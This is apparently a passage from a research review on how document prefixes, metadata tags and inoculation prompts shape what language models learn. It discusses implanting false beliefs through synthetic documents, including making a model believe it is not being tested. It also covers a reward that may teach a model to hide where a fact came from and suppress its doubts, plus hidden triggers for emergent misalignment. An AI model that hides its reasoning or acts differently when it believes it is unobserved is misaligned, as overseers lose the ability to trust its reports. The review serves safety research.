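Slocum and colleagues suspect that the instruction leads the model to play a role, and that training then changes the role rather than the model's ordinary beliefs. The explanation of inoculation based on surprise also fits, since an instruction to assert something false should make a false answer predictable. A warning gives no such reason to predict that the document will assert the claim. But the longer warning summarized the false account, which must have made much of the document easier to predict, and the model still learned the plausible claims. Predictable content is apparently not enough, and the prefix may also have to explain why the speaker would say it.

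### The line between real and invented things

If a model learns claims regardless of their source, training it on fabricated documents might do more than teach it those claims. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that such training can make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, an effect they call reality drift.

The researchers trained assistant models on synthetic documents describing a model with an unusual trait, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. Such documents often mention invented companies and people, and a model that has learned from them should treat those as real. The researchers asked about things unrelated to the documents. They made up the name Tavoxidine, for example, gave the model the text "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and measured how likely it was to continue with "real".

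Before training on the documents, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. Afterward, it gave 53%. The figure for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. The average gap between the probabilities given to real and made-up things shrank from 87 percentage points to 31 in the Qwen model, and from 78 to 23 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the effect depends on the documents. When the researchers implanted ordinary false claims in the Qwen model, the gap shrank only to 67 points.

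Putting a short tag in front of every document, with the loss masked on the tag, reduced the damage. The Qwen model's average belief in famous fictional things fell from 52% to 26%, and in made-up things from 59% to 28%. Nutter and colleagues say the tag "largely removes" the drift, though by these figures it roughly halved these beliefs. The tag also made the model show the intended trait less. So even a prefix with no information about truth can limit how far a document's effects spread, which counts against the simplest form of the indifference view.

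A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, reports a related effect inside the model. The author used a probe to score 40 plainly true or false statements. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average gap between the scores of true and false statements was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on a false claim. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap unchanged. The author concludes that false facts in particular blur the distinction between true and false, but training on maths problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75. A change of subject may therefore explain much of the effect, and the sample of 40 statements is small.

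### Asserting a view and describing a scene

Other experiments suggest that a passage's tone affects what a model learns from it. The experimenters finetuned two small models on pairs of short passages about animals, with each pair meant to differ in one feature of style. Compared with their neutral partners, passages that took a position, for instance by calling a rescue a moral duty, moved the models towards answers in favour of animal welfare. Hedged passages and passages full of sensory detail moved them away from such answers.

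The design doesn't support much confidence in this. Many of the pairs differ in content as well as style. In one pair, the animal is bleeding from deep cuts in one version and resting unharmed in the other. In another, leaving an animal trapped is cruel in one version and a contamination risk in the other. The test also mixes style with content. It compares the probabilities of two prepared answers, and the answers that favour animals tend to be plain assertions, while the others concede a point and then reject it. A model that had only picked up an assertive style from its training passages would appear to have become more concerned about animals. Each training set also had only 100 passages of about 140 characters.

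Even if the result held, it would be about the words of the passage, so it wouldn't show what happens when only the text before them changes.

### Why the result may not carry over to pretraining

A defender of the trust view can reply that the theory does not cover prefixes like a famous name in a document. In the alias experiment, a tag came to affect what the model learned because the model could compare the text after it with other training data. Slocum and colleagues' models could not make this comparison, because each was trained on only one version of the documents. No model saw a credible source and a dubious one in the same training run, and nothing in that run showed either to be wrong.

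This reply is only partly convincing. The model had seen the track records of famous institutions in pretraining and could have used them. But the amount of training may have hidden a small advantage. If 10,000 documents are enough to establish a plausible claim without a credible source, a good source can add little in a test with 40,000. A fairer test would use perhaps 2,000 documents, where belief is only starting to form, and would mix reliable and unreliable sources in one run.

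Training on forty thousand documents about a single claim is also very unlike pretraining, where a claim appears among millions of unrelated passages and often alongside others that deny it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this kind of training biases a model's activations towards the implanted subject. Using fewer documents or adding ordinary web text reduced the bias but also affected how strongly the model believed the claim. Some of what looks like belief may therefore come from concentrating the training on one subject.

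The timing of training also matters. Researchers usually add the documents to a finished assistant, which can damage it. Højmark and Scheurer report that one model's answers turned into gibberish 2% to 10% of the time. When Nutter and colleagues instead added their documents before post-training, the model believed the documents' own inventions just as firmly, but its belief in unrelated fictions was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's. The early-trained model also showed the intended trait less strongly, and its post-training was brief by commercial standards. Even so, reality drift seems to be mostly a side effect of late finetuning rather than a general result of reading false text.

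The training run by Sutradhar and Roger is closer to what the reply requires. It used about 1,000 false facts instead of one, each stated in a prefix, so the model could learn what the prefix was for. When the prompt contained no fact, the model was no more likely to believe the false facts than before training. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which models trained on a single claim lost.

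That outcome, however, held only at the lowest of the three learning rates tested, which made the smallest changes to the weights at each step. At higher rates, the model treated the false facts as true even without the prefix. At the lowest rate, it treated them as true without the prefix in 56% of cases when the researchers left out the ordinary conversations that made up about 6% of the training data.

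## What the model keeps when the prefix is taken away

The four views disagree first about what happens when a model trained with a prefix has to work without one. Removing the prefix does almost no harm in some experiments and a great deal in others, depending on what the model was learning and what else was in its training data.

### A tenth of the training without addresses

Gao and colleagues trained four models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens each, changing only which documents had a web address in front. They then tested all four without addresses.

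| Training documents | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain | 42.7 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
| All with addresses | 28.8 | 37.2 | 50.3 |
| 90% with addresses, 10% plain, mixed throughout | 43.1 | 63.7 | 56.4 |
| 90% with addresses, then 10% plain (cooldown) | 44.1 | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Training only with addresses lowered the average by 5.4 points, but CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, account for more than three quarters of the loss. On the easier questions from the same science collection, the model lost only 2.7 points, and on TruthfulQA it scored 41.0, compared with 35.2 for the standard model. The model seems to have had much of the knowledge but failed to use it on certain kinds of question, since a model that had learned fewer facts would probably have done somewhat worse on every test.

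The effect of the cooldown supports this reading. A cooldown lasts only 16 billion tokens and comes at the end of training, when each update changes the weights least. A standard model scored 48.7 after its first 16 billion tokens and gained only 0.7 points from its last 16 billion. A cooldown is therefore too short to teach a model most of what it needs to score 56.7, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights, and the plain documents taught the model to use it without an address.

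Doubling the cooldown to 20% of training left the average almost unchanged at 56.8, and tripling it lowered the average to 56.2. Mixing the plain documents in from the start scored only 0.3 points lower than using a cooldown. That gap comes from single training runs, so it is weak evidence for saving the plain documents until the end.

After this practice, putting a suitable address back in front of the test questions raises a model's average score by only about half a point. The gain was about that size in the MeCo experiment. The average rose from 47.8 to 48.3 in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, and from 52.4 to 53.0 when Li and colleagues ran the MeCo model on their own set of tests.

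Source information matters more for predicting text. *MAPLE* compared models that had it in training, in testing, in both or in neither. The models that had it in both were best at predicting text from their own continent.

### Grammars with the rules named in front

Higuchi and colleagues found a much larger loss when they trained small models on sentences from artificial grammars, which let them control exactly what the prefix revealed. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, which a rule replaces with two or three others. Further rules replace each of those, and after five rounds the sentence is between 32 and 243 symbols long. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars.

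The prefix named the sets of rules used in the first round, the first three rounds or all five. For half of the training sentences, blank placeholders replaced these names, and the loss always excluded the prefix. A comparison model was trained with placeholders only. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence without naming any rules and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

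| Rounds named in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

After five tokens, the models trained with the most information almost always failed. The check accepted even sentences that mixed rules from different grammars, so these models weren't just choosing the wrong grammar. After 25 tokens, the models that had seen one or three rounds named scored about six points higher than the comparison model, roughly twice the reported spread. The model that had seen all five named scored about the same as the comparison model.

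The researchers also trained probes to read the grammar from the models' activations. For the first five tokens of a sentence, the probes did no better than chance on the models trained with prefixes that named three or five rounds, but did better on the comparison model. By 50 to 100 tokens, most of the difference had disappeared.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the weighted average from the Varga example. To finish a sentence, a model must infer the grammar from the opening words, which sets the weights, and then continue under that grammar. Training on sentences without metadata gives it practice at both steps, but when a prefix names the grammar, it practices only the second. A long prompt makes the grammar easy to infer, so a model trained with prefixes can benefit from its better grasp of each grammar.

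The argument explains why labelled sentences don't teach a model to infer the source. It is less clear why the other half of the model's training data taught it so little about inferring the source, when 10% plain text was enough for the MeCo model.

All the models predicted the next token about equally well when tested without metadata. After five tokens, the loss was 0.8867 for the comparison model and 0.8866 for the one trained with full metadata. Higuchi and colleagues think that models trained with metadata know each grammar better, which makes up for their worse guesses about which one applies. It would be a strange coincidence, though, if the two effects balanced this closely at every position tested.

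The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because one wrong symbol makes a whole sentence ungrammatical and the model has to continue from its own mistakes. So the fall from 81% to 0% is a poor guide to how much a model trained on real text would lose.

The pattern is much weaker on web pages. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested seven models trained with metadata. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the standard model averaged 46.7, the model trained with topic labels 46.3, and the model trained with quality scores 45.8. With five examples, all three were within 0.1 points of each other. Longer prompts raised the scores of six of the seven models but did not change the standard model's score. The losses are probably small because a web page usually shows what kind of page it is within a sentence or two.

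Detailed labels may even help a model recognize a text's topic without being given a label. Fan and colleagues probed models with the prefix left empty, and could identify a document's topic better from those trained with fine-grained labels than from those trained with coarse ones. They used real documents, which contain many more clues than five symbols from an artificial grammar.

### Facts behind a tag

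Knowing what kind of text is coming is different from believing a particular claim. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that contained false claims and were preceded by a masked tag, then questioned the models without the tag. The models still believed the false claims but mentioned them less often.

One of the false claims was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. A model trained on the documents alone would bring up Relyvrio when someone asked how the US drug regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases, and could even mention it in advice about a career in healthcare policy. The tag was meant to reduce such mentions. The researchers counted every mention of a claim's subject, whether or not the model repeated the claim.

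Mixing in ordinary web pages made these mentions less frequent, and adding the tag reduced them further, especially in answers to loosely related questions. The tag also had a strong effect when the researchers told the model it had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what the information was about. Models trained without the tag could sometimes name the subject, while those trained with it almost never could in a single answer. The models did about equally well when the researchers called the information true, so they were apparently naming a subject prominent in their training without recognizing it as false.

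The tag did not hide the subject completely. The model still mentioned it somewhat more often than the original model did. Asking about "surprising beliefs" often led the model to mention it, probably because the synthetic documents contain so many words that express surprise.

According to Slocum and colleagues, when a model trains on tens of thousands of documents about one subject, a general bias towards that subject lowers its loss. If all of those documents begin with a tag, the model can limit the bias to text that follows the tag. The web pages show the model what text without the tag is like. When the researchers kept the tag but left out the web pages, the model mentioned the subject more often.

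The same reasoning may explain why the belief wasn't limited to tagged text. Few ordinary web pages give an oven temperature for cakes, so almost nothing in the training mixture penalizes the model for predicting 450°F when there is no tag. The model can learn that untagged text is usually about other things without learning that it gives 350°F as the temperature for baking cakes.

### Longer prefixes and what they cost

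Slocum and colleagues tried several other prefixes, always masked. One was a summary of the document, and another was a request the document might answer, such as a request for an article about how scientists discovered cubic gravity. They used these requests both as plain text and as a user's message, with the document as the assistant's reply. They also masked the first third of each document, which made its opening a prefix for the rest.

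Masking generally made the model mention the subject less, but some masking methods also weakened its belief in the claim. The plain tag gave the best balance. Invented conversations also worked well when the researchers masked the user's side and mixed in ordinary conversations.

A more informative prefix could plausibly weaken belief. A summary makes much of the document easier to predict, leaving the model less to learn. Masking the first third of the document means the model doesn't have to predict that part, which quite possibly includes the sentence that states the claim. A constant tag can reveal the general subject, but not how one document differs from another.

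It is less clear why belief weakened on two of the harder tests when the researchers included the tag in the loss. A model should learn to predict one constant tag almost perfectly within a few hundred documents, so including it should make very little difference. The researchers give no explanation, and the result may be due to chance.

Whether it is good for a model to learn a fact without mentioning it depends on the purpose of the training. Højmark and Scheurer wanted their models to act on the implanted facts. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that they dropped the tag because it seemed to make the facts less available. They also tried putting their test prompts in front of the training documents, so that the models would associate the facts with a prefix that was also present during the tests. This improved recall more than anything else they tried, but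 some of the models began to produce text that resembled raw web text and became much worse assistants, so the researchers largely stopped using the method.

### One model for thousands of facts

Sutradhar and Roger used a prefix that stated the claim itself. They wanted a quicker way to give a model false beliefs, such as that it is not being tested, for use in safety tests. Ordinary synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of facts, so they tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a certain part of its prompt.

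A language model wrote about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, from films to physics. The facts fell into the same four types as Slocum and colleagues' claims, from blatant falsehoods to plausible recent events. For each fact, other models wrote up to 500 documents that treated it as true. The documents varied in type, length, style, and whether they stated the fact or just assumed it. One training example starts by stating that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared and continues with an essay saying goodbye to it.

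The main model, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 1,000 facts and half a million examples. Some of the examples were ordinary conversations in which the place for the fact was missing, empty or filled with something irrelevant. The original model wrote the answers in these conversations, and training on them taught the main model to behave as usual when no relevant fact was present.

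The researchers then measured how often the model acted on a new false fact without citing the prompt in its answer or reasoning. For example, one prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the model reasoned "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995" and answered 28, assuming the year was 2023.

They repeated the training with different numbers of facts, using 100 documents for each fact. On simple questions about unseen facts, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts. Each tenfold increase in facts then added about ten percentage points, bringing the rate to 86% at 10,000 facts.

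Adding more documents about the same facts helped much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the rate from 21% to 32%. This suggests that the model was learning a general habit, which takes many different facts to learn.

The habit carried over less well to false claims from two public collections, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan." The rate was about 16% after training on 100 facts and 60% after 4,000, compared with 54% and 76% for unseen facts from the researchers' own collection. With 100 training facts, much of the success seems to depend on the facts being written in a familiar way.

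### What leaks out of the prefix

In the main training run, the model did not carry the facts over to text without the prefix, but only because the researchers combined a low learning rate with the ordinary conversations. Without the conversations, the model treated 56% of the false facts as true when the prefix was absent, and this share rose to 67% and then 77% as the learning rate increased. A prefix that states a fact in full is therefore not enough on its own to prevent this carryover.

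The researchers found a subtler leak in the model's activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the network into the words they point towards. They then counted the words about falsehood, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", among the top ten at each position.

They took false statements from an existing dataset and put them in the system prompt, some in the part reserved for facts and some outside it. In the original model, the average count was 1.46 inside that part and 1.74 outside. After training, it fell to almost zero inside and about 0.3 outside. The model had learned to accept statements in the part reserved for facts, and some of this seems to have spread to the rest of the prompt. Refitting the lens to the trained model gave the same result, so an inaccurate lens is unlikely to explain the drop.

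### Belief under challenge

Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 comparison models, each on 10,000 documents about one fact, with no prefix. The single model's results were close to theirs when a question depended on the fact indirectly, such as a question that called for a rough estimate or asked about consequences. On practical tasks, such as debugging code, the single model named the prompt as its source much more often than they did.

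The comparison models also did better on questions that assumed the true facts. One prompt stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The user then asked which ferry routes give the best view of the city's skyline, so the model could only stick to the false claims by contradicting the question.

In another test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The single model still asserted the false fact in 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model and a higher rate for the comparison models. Blatant falsehoods and claims about recent events were hard to maintain. The model tended to attribute the claims about recent events to the prompt because it had no other information about them.

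Model size may be a more serious problem. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters acted on the false fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the prompt as an instruction. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs from ordinary document finetuning were at least as strong in larger models, across several families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. One larger model isn't much evidence, but it suggests that making a model believe its prompt may become harder as models improve.

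### Rewarding the model for not citing its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to solve the citation problem with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 when it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in its answer or reasoning, and 0 otherwise. This raised its scores on most tests, and on some it matched the comparison models. It also kept its position slightly more often when the user objected, in 55% of conversations.

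The reward is almost the same as the measure of belief, and a model can earn it either by believing the fact or by learning not to say where the fact came from. The researchers acknowledge this problem. In one of their failed runs, which used a higher learning rate, the model scored 100% after its reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, which left very little text in which it could mention the prompt.

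The lens is a check that the reward did not directly train against. It showed few signs that the model registered the facts as false, either before or after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, these signs had no clear relationship to how often the model gave up a fact when challenged. Afterward, the model more often gave up the facts with more of these signs (a correlation of −0.37), so it may have learned not to express some doubts that it still had. Its resistance to objections, which improved by only 8 percentage points, is better evidence of belief than its silence about the prompt.

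### What the text without a prefix teaches

A model seems to restrict what it learned to contexts with the prefix mainly when the rest of its training favors that restriction. The documents without prefixes in a cooldown are ordinary web pages, and general knowledge helps to predict them, so training makes that knowledge available without an address. Slocum and colleagues' web pages rarely concern the implanted subject, and they train the model not to bring it up without training it to doubt the claim. Sutradhar and Roger's ordinary conversations use the original model's answers, which show no trace of the false facts, and including these conversations in training restricted the facts to contexts with the prefix.

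The prefix's content probably matters too. Unlike a constant tag, Sutradhar and Roger's prefix states the claim, so the model should have less to store in its weights. They also used far fewer documents per fact than Slocum and colleagues, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Inoculation prompting fits this pattern less well, since the unwanted trait is largely absent without the instruction and returns with it, even when every training example includes the instruction. This may be because the model already has a well-established way of behaving without the instruction.

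The indifference view best fits a specific claim repeated many times behind a prefix that doesn't explain it. The confinement view fits habits better, such as which subjects a model raises, what it accepts from its prompt and which requested traits it shows. General knowledge survives the loss of the prefix, as the speed view holds, provided that the model has had some training without it. But a model that is always given the source may never learn to infer it from a few words.

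Suppose a model is trained on thousands of passages from source B that call Ilse Varga a thief, each with B's name in front, mixed with ordinary text about other things. Without B's name, the model should rarely mention her, but if someone asks about her, it should still say she is a thief. If the ordinary text also included enough passages calling her a chemist, B's name would help the model predict which description follows, and the model should then answer "thief" mainly after B's name.

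## Whether the meaning of the prefix matters

A web address groups pages from the same site, and its words also hint at what the site is like. Researchers can separate these two functions by replacing each site's address with a random string, which keeps the grouping but removes the hint. Under the speed view, this should make no difference, but the confinement view seems to require a meaningful prefix.

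### Random strings in place of addresses

Gao and colleagues tried this and several other substitutes in their 1.6-billion-parameter model, keeping the rest of the MeCo recipe the same.

| Prefix | Example | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Domain | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
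| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |
| Ending of the domain | org | 56.2 |

The random strings worked as well as the real domains as prefixes. They also removed the similarities between related domain names, such as the shared ending of university sites, so the model had to learn about each site separately.

Each score comes from a single run, so the order of the four best prefixes isn't meaningful, and even the drop to 56.2 is weak evidence. The result for random strings is more reliable, because it depends only on whether the gain persisted. In another test, the researchers kept the most common domains and replaced all the others with "unknown". Scores fell by a few tenths of a point, which suggests that rare sites contribute to the benefit too.

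The meaning of a prefix still matters when it is used to steer the model. An invented address such as factquizmaster.com can help only if the model has learned how the words in an address relate to the page. A model trained with random strings as prefixes could not interpret a new string.

### Fine and coarse labels

The ending "org" covers a huge number of unrelated pages. Fan and colleagues argue that metadata speeds up learning only when it is finer-grained than that. They repeated the set-up of *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, in which quality scores and topic labels had not helped, and added finer-grained versions of both.

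The original quality scores were whole numbers, and because the dataset leaves out pages that scored below 3, only three values remained. The finer version kept one decimal place. For topics, the researchers replaced the fixed list of labels with short phrases from a language model, such as "quantum physics, research paper". They also tried putting each kind of metadata after the text instead of before it.

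| Metadata | Possible values | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | Nearly one per page | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, whole numbers | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, one decimal place | About 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | Unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five tokens that never change | 1 | 47.1 | Not tested |

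The standard model scored 46.7 after training on 100 billion tokens. A model trained with the finer quality scores in front of the text reached that level after 60 billion tokens, and one trained with freely worded topics in front reached it after 80 billion. Scores above 46.7 are averages of three runs, so they are more reliable than most results on this subject, but the standard model's own score seems to come from one run.

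These results settle an apparent conflict between two studies. Gao and colleagues found topics almost as useful as addresses, but their topics were phrases a language model had written freely. The earlier EPFL study, which took its topics from a fixed list, found them useless for learning. The results also weaken an objection to the idea that models learn to prioritize useful documents. The objection was that quality scores hadn't helped, but those scores had only three values and so carried very little information. A finer score did help.

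"Finer" must mean more than "having more groups", because the decimal quality score, with about 26 values, helped, while the fixed topic list, with 576 combinations, didn't. Perhaps a label helps when it supplies something that the opening of the page doesn't. A reader can usually tell a page's topic from its first sentence or two, but not its exact quality. This is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

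The benefits of useful prefixes also don't add together. A model trained with both the address and the decimal quality score learned faster at first, but ended up performing about the same as a model trained without metadata. This is strange, because the model could have ignored the score and used the address. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* suggests that the groups a model infers from addresses may conflict with the groups the researchers' labels impose.

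A written critique is an even more detailed label. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes training models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters with a language model's feedback placed before each piece of training data. Training used computing power up to 2.8 times as efficiently. A critique is both detailed and meaningful, so this gain alone doesn't show which property matters.

### The copying effect

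Unlike a quality score, a page's full web address often shares words with the page. Fan and colleagues divided addresses into three parts and trained a model with each part placed before the page. The average score was 46.6 with only "https://", 46.9 with the path (everything after the domain), 47.2 with the domain, and 47.7 with the whole address.

The path alone lowered the training loss almost as fast as the whole address did, yet it barely improved the test scores. The researchers call this a copying effect. A path such as "/wiki/Metadata" works as a brief summary, so the model can predict the word "metadata" by copying it from the prefix, which lowers the loss without teaching the model anything more about metadata.

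The other helpful kinds of metadata had no such effect on the loss, and random strings give the model nothing to copy. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit.

The model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, also doesn't show which part of the address is useful. Most of the attention on the address went to "https://", which is the same on nearly every page and didn't help. Models often direct spare attention to a constant opening token.

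### Labels after the text and empty tokens

Freely worded topic labels helped as much after the text as before it, even though a label after the text can't help the model predict that text. So at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on having a prefix. Practice at recognizing what kind of document it is reading seems to be enough to give the model that part of the benefit.

The decimal quality score helped when placed before the text but not after it. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model concentrated too much on predicting the exact number, which it did very accurately. Their probes give this some support, since they detected quality slightly better in this model than in the one that predicted whole numbers, but topic less well. The test scores support it less, because the whole gap between the two models comes from one test about social situations, where the decimal model scored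 36.5 and the whole-number model scored 40.6. The decimal model did very slightly better on the other eight tests combined.

The benefit of the five unchanging tokens is harder to explain. The researchers put the same five new tokens in front of 90% of the training sequences, so the tokens couldn't be used to sort documents into groups. The average score still rose to 47.1, while a pair of empty markers left it at 46.7. The model seems to have done some sorting by quality on its own, since its attention to the fourth token was lower for high-quality documents than for worse ones. Its attention showed no such pattern for topic or format.

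Probes of the finished models also suggest that metadata improves how models organize information. Probes did worst on the standard model when identifying a document's quality, its topic, or which of 13 *Guardian* journalists wrote it. Training with decimal quality scores gave some of the best results for topic, so the benefit wasn't limited to what the labels described. But the topic results followed no consistent pattern, and Fan and colleagues say they still don't clearly understand why metadata works.

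### Instructions that fit the trait

For inoculation prompting, the wording matters much more. Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with four different system prompts, then tested it for emergent misalignment without those prompts.

| System prompt in training | Did it reduce emergent misalignment? |
|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Yes |
| A statement that the model's code "often has a subtle error of some sort" | Yes |
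| An almost identical statement, noting only that users often ask for code | No |
| A meaningless trigger string | No |

The two statements about code had nearly the same length and structure, so a fixed prefix of the right shape was not enough.

In the experiment on capitalized Spanish answers, Tan and colleagues tested two copies of a Qwen model, one inoculated against Spanish and the other against capitals. Under a new prompt that asked for concise answers, the first copy wrote capitalized English 75% of the time and never wrote Spanish without capitals. The second wrote Spanish without capitals 96% of the time and never wrote capitalized English. If only the presence of a fixed prefix mattered, the two copies should have behaved alike. The sizes of these effects depend on the test prompt, however. When it was just "You are a helpful assistant", the first copy wrote capitalized English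 only 35% of the time.

In a variation of their experiment with Alice and Bob, Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are Alice" confined German to Alice only if the model had already linked that prompt with German. They first taught a model to answer in German as Alice and in Spanish as Bob, then finetuned it on German answers preceded by "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model also learned to answer in German as Bob.

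Other results suggest that a prefix's meaning doesn't fully explain its effect. "You are malicious" prevented nearly all emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective. The researchers also studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. After finetuning on those lists, another copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Training prompts about loving owls and about hating owls both prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" apparently mattered more than the attitude the prompt expressed.

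### Irrelevant sentences that also work

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke tested sentences unrelated to the traits, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They confirmed that these sentences didn't bring out the traits in an untrained model. In most of their experiments, training with at least one such sentence still weakened a trait when the model was tested without the sentence. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while a prompt describing general misalignment didn't reduce it at all.

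This contradicts the four-prompt comparison, but the evidence is weaker. Riché and Warncke used smaller models and one run per condition, and the irrelevant sentences had inconsistent effects. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, these sentences made both traits spread more. Irrelevant text can evidently confine a trait, but nobody could predict which trait a given sentence would affect.

### A new token with a taught meaning

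O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) controlled the prefix's meaning directly in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They midtrained it on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, named by the new token, and behave well otherwise. After some ordinary chat training, they finetuned the model on about 18,000 examples of dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, using a system prompt that put it in this mode.

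Without the token in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misaligned answers on broader tests 17% of the time. A comparison model that had the same system prompts but none of the documents did so 49% and 41% of the time. Its prompts spelled out the token's name, which includes the word "quarantine", in ordinary tokens, so the everyday associations of that word were not enough to produce the lower rates.

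The researchers also taught the token irrelevant meanings. In some documents, the mode made an AI relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in others it changed nothing. On average, these versions cut risky advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by about 13. Documents about unsafe behaviour cut them by about 32 and 20 points. Relevance therefore accounted for most of the drop in risky advice but only about a third of the drop in broader misalignment.

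In reinforcement learning, relevance mattered more, and prefixes with irrelevant meanings often failed to stop misalignment from spreading. But in a 550-billion-parameter model, documents about harmless behaviour worked about as well as those about unsafe behaviour. The researchers had tuned their method for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the result for the larger one may be weak evidence about the effect of size.

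The model also gave risky advice when the test prompt left out the new token and placed it in another mode. It did so 38% of the time in "sandbox mode", 43% in "simulation mode" and 51% in "quarantine mode". Before finetuning, none of these prompts had produced risky advice. The model may have responded to related meanings or to the familiar sentence structure, and a control such as "gardening mode" would help to tell which.

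Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. Prompts are more likely to do so when they produce activations in the model similar to those the training prompt produced. Two prompts can produce similar activations without meaning the same thing, which could also explain why an instruction to hate owls can work in place of one to love them.

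### Meaning or contrast

These findings may be compatible if a prefix can organize knowledge just by sorting text into groups, but can change how a behaviour generalizes only when the model already understands the prefix. The difference may come from the training data. A model pretrained with addresses sees many different prefixes in front of different kinds of text, so it can learn what each prefix goes with, even if the prefix is a random string. In most inoculation experiments, every example has an instruction asking for the same thing, so the model can't learn from the data which part of the answer the instruction accounts for and has to rely on what it learned earlier.

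But if that is the reason, what matters may be whether the training data include a contrast, rather than whether the model is learning knowledge or behaviour. Tan and colleagues' work on hidden triggers supports this. Putting a meaningless string in front of every insecure program didn't prevent general misalignment. When the data also included secure code without the string, the model learned to misbehave only when the string was present. The comparison isn't perfect, because the secure examples also trained good behaviour directly, but it shows that a string with no prior meaning can confine a behaviour to prompts that contain it.

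The same rule covers two earlier cases. Random tags affected what a model learned about aliases once the tags had different track records. A meaningless document tag limited how often a model mentioned a subject, partly because the training data also included ordinary web pages without the tag.

Some results fit neither version well. Riché and Warncke's irrelevant sentences confined traits even though they preceded every training example. If the model's earlier training supplied the contrast, the meaningless string before all the insecure code should have worked too, but it did not. The five unchanging tokens improved general test scores even though they did not distinguish one training example from another. And if the model's understanding of the prefix matters, "evil" should work nearly as well as "malicious", but it did not.

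The comparison between knowledge and behaviour is also confounded. The evidence on knowledge comes mostly from models trained from scratch with many different prefixes, while the evidence on behaviour comes mostly from finished models finetuned with a single prefix. The stage of training or the number of prefixes could explain the difference.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would invent several news outlets, each with its own facts and its own odd habit, such as ending every article with a riddle. They would finetune copies of one model on the articles, with either a description of the outlet's habit or a random string before each article. Half of the copies would also train on plain articles without the habits. They would then remove the prefixes, ask the models about the facts and check whether the odd habits appear in the answers.

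If confining a behaviour requires a prefix that the model already understands, random strings should preserve the facts, but the riddles should spread with or without the plain articles. If contrast with the plain articles is enough, random strings should confine the riddles whenever those articles are included. If random strings confine the riddles even without the plain articles, the irrelevant sentences about Venus would look less like an exception.

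## What prefaces and source labels do to human readers

A random string placed before web pages can help a language model learn from them, but it presumably wouldn't help a person understand an obscure paragraph. Psychologists have long given people the same text with a different title, role, source or warning, and then tested them without that addition.

Tversky and Kahneman's famous 1981 framing experiment changed the wording of the options rather than adding text before them, so it has no bearing on prefixes. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome. When it was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% did. *CogBias* (2026), a study of such biases in language models, lists this design among the sources for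 its paired prompts.

### A title for an obscure passage

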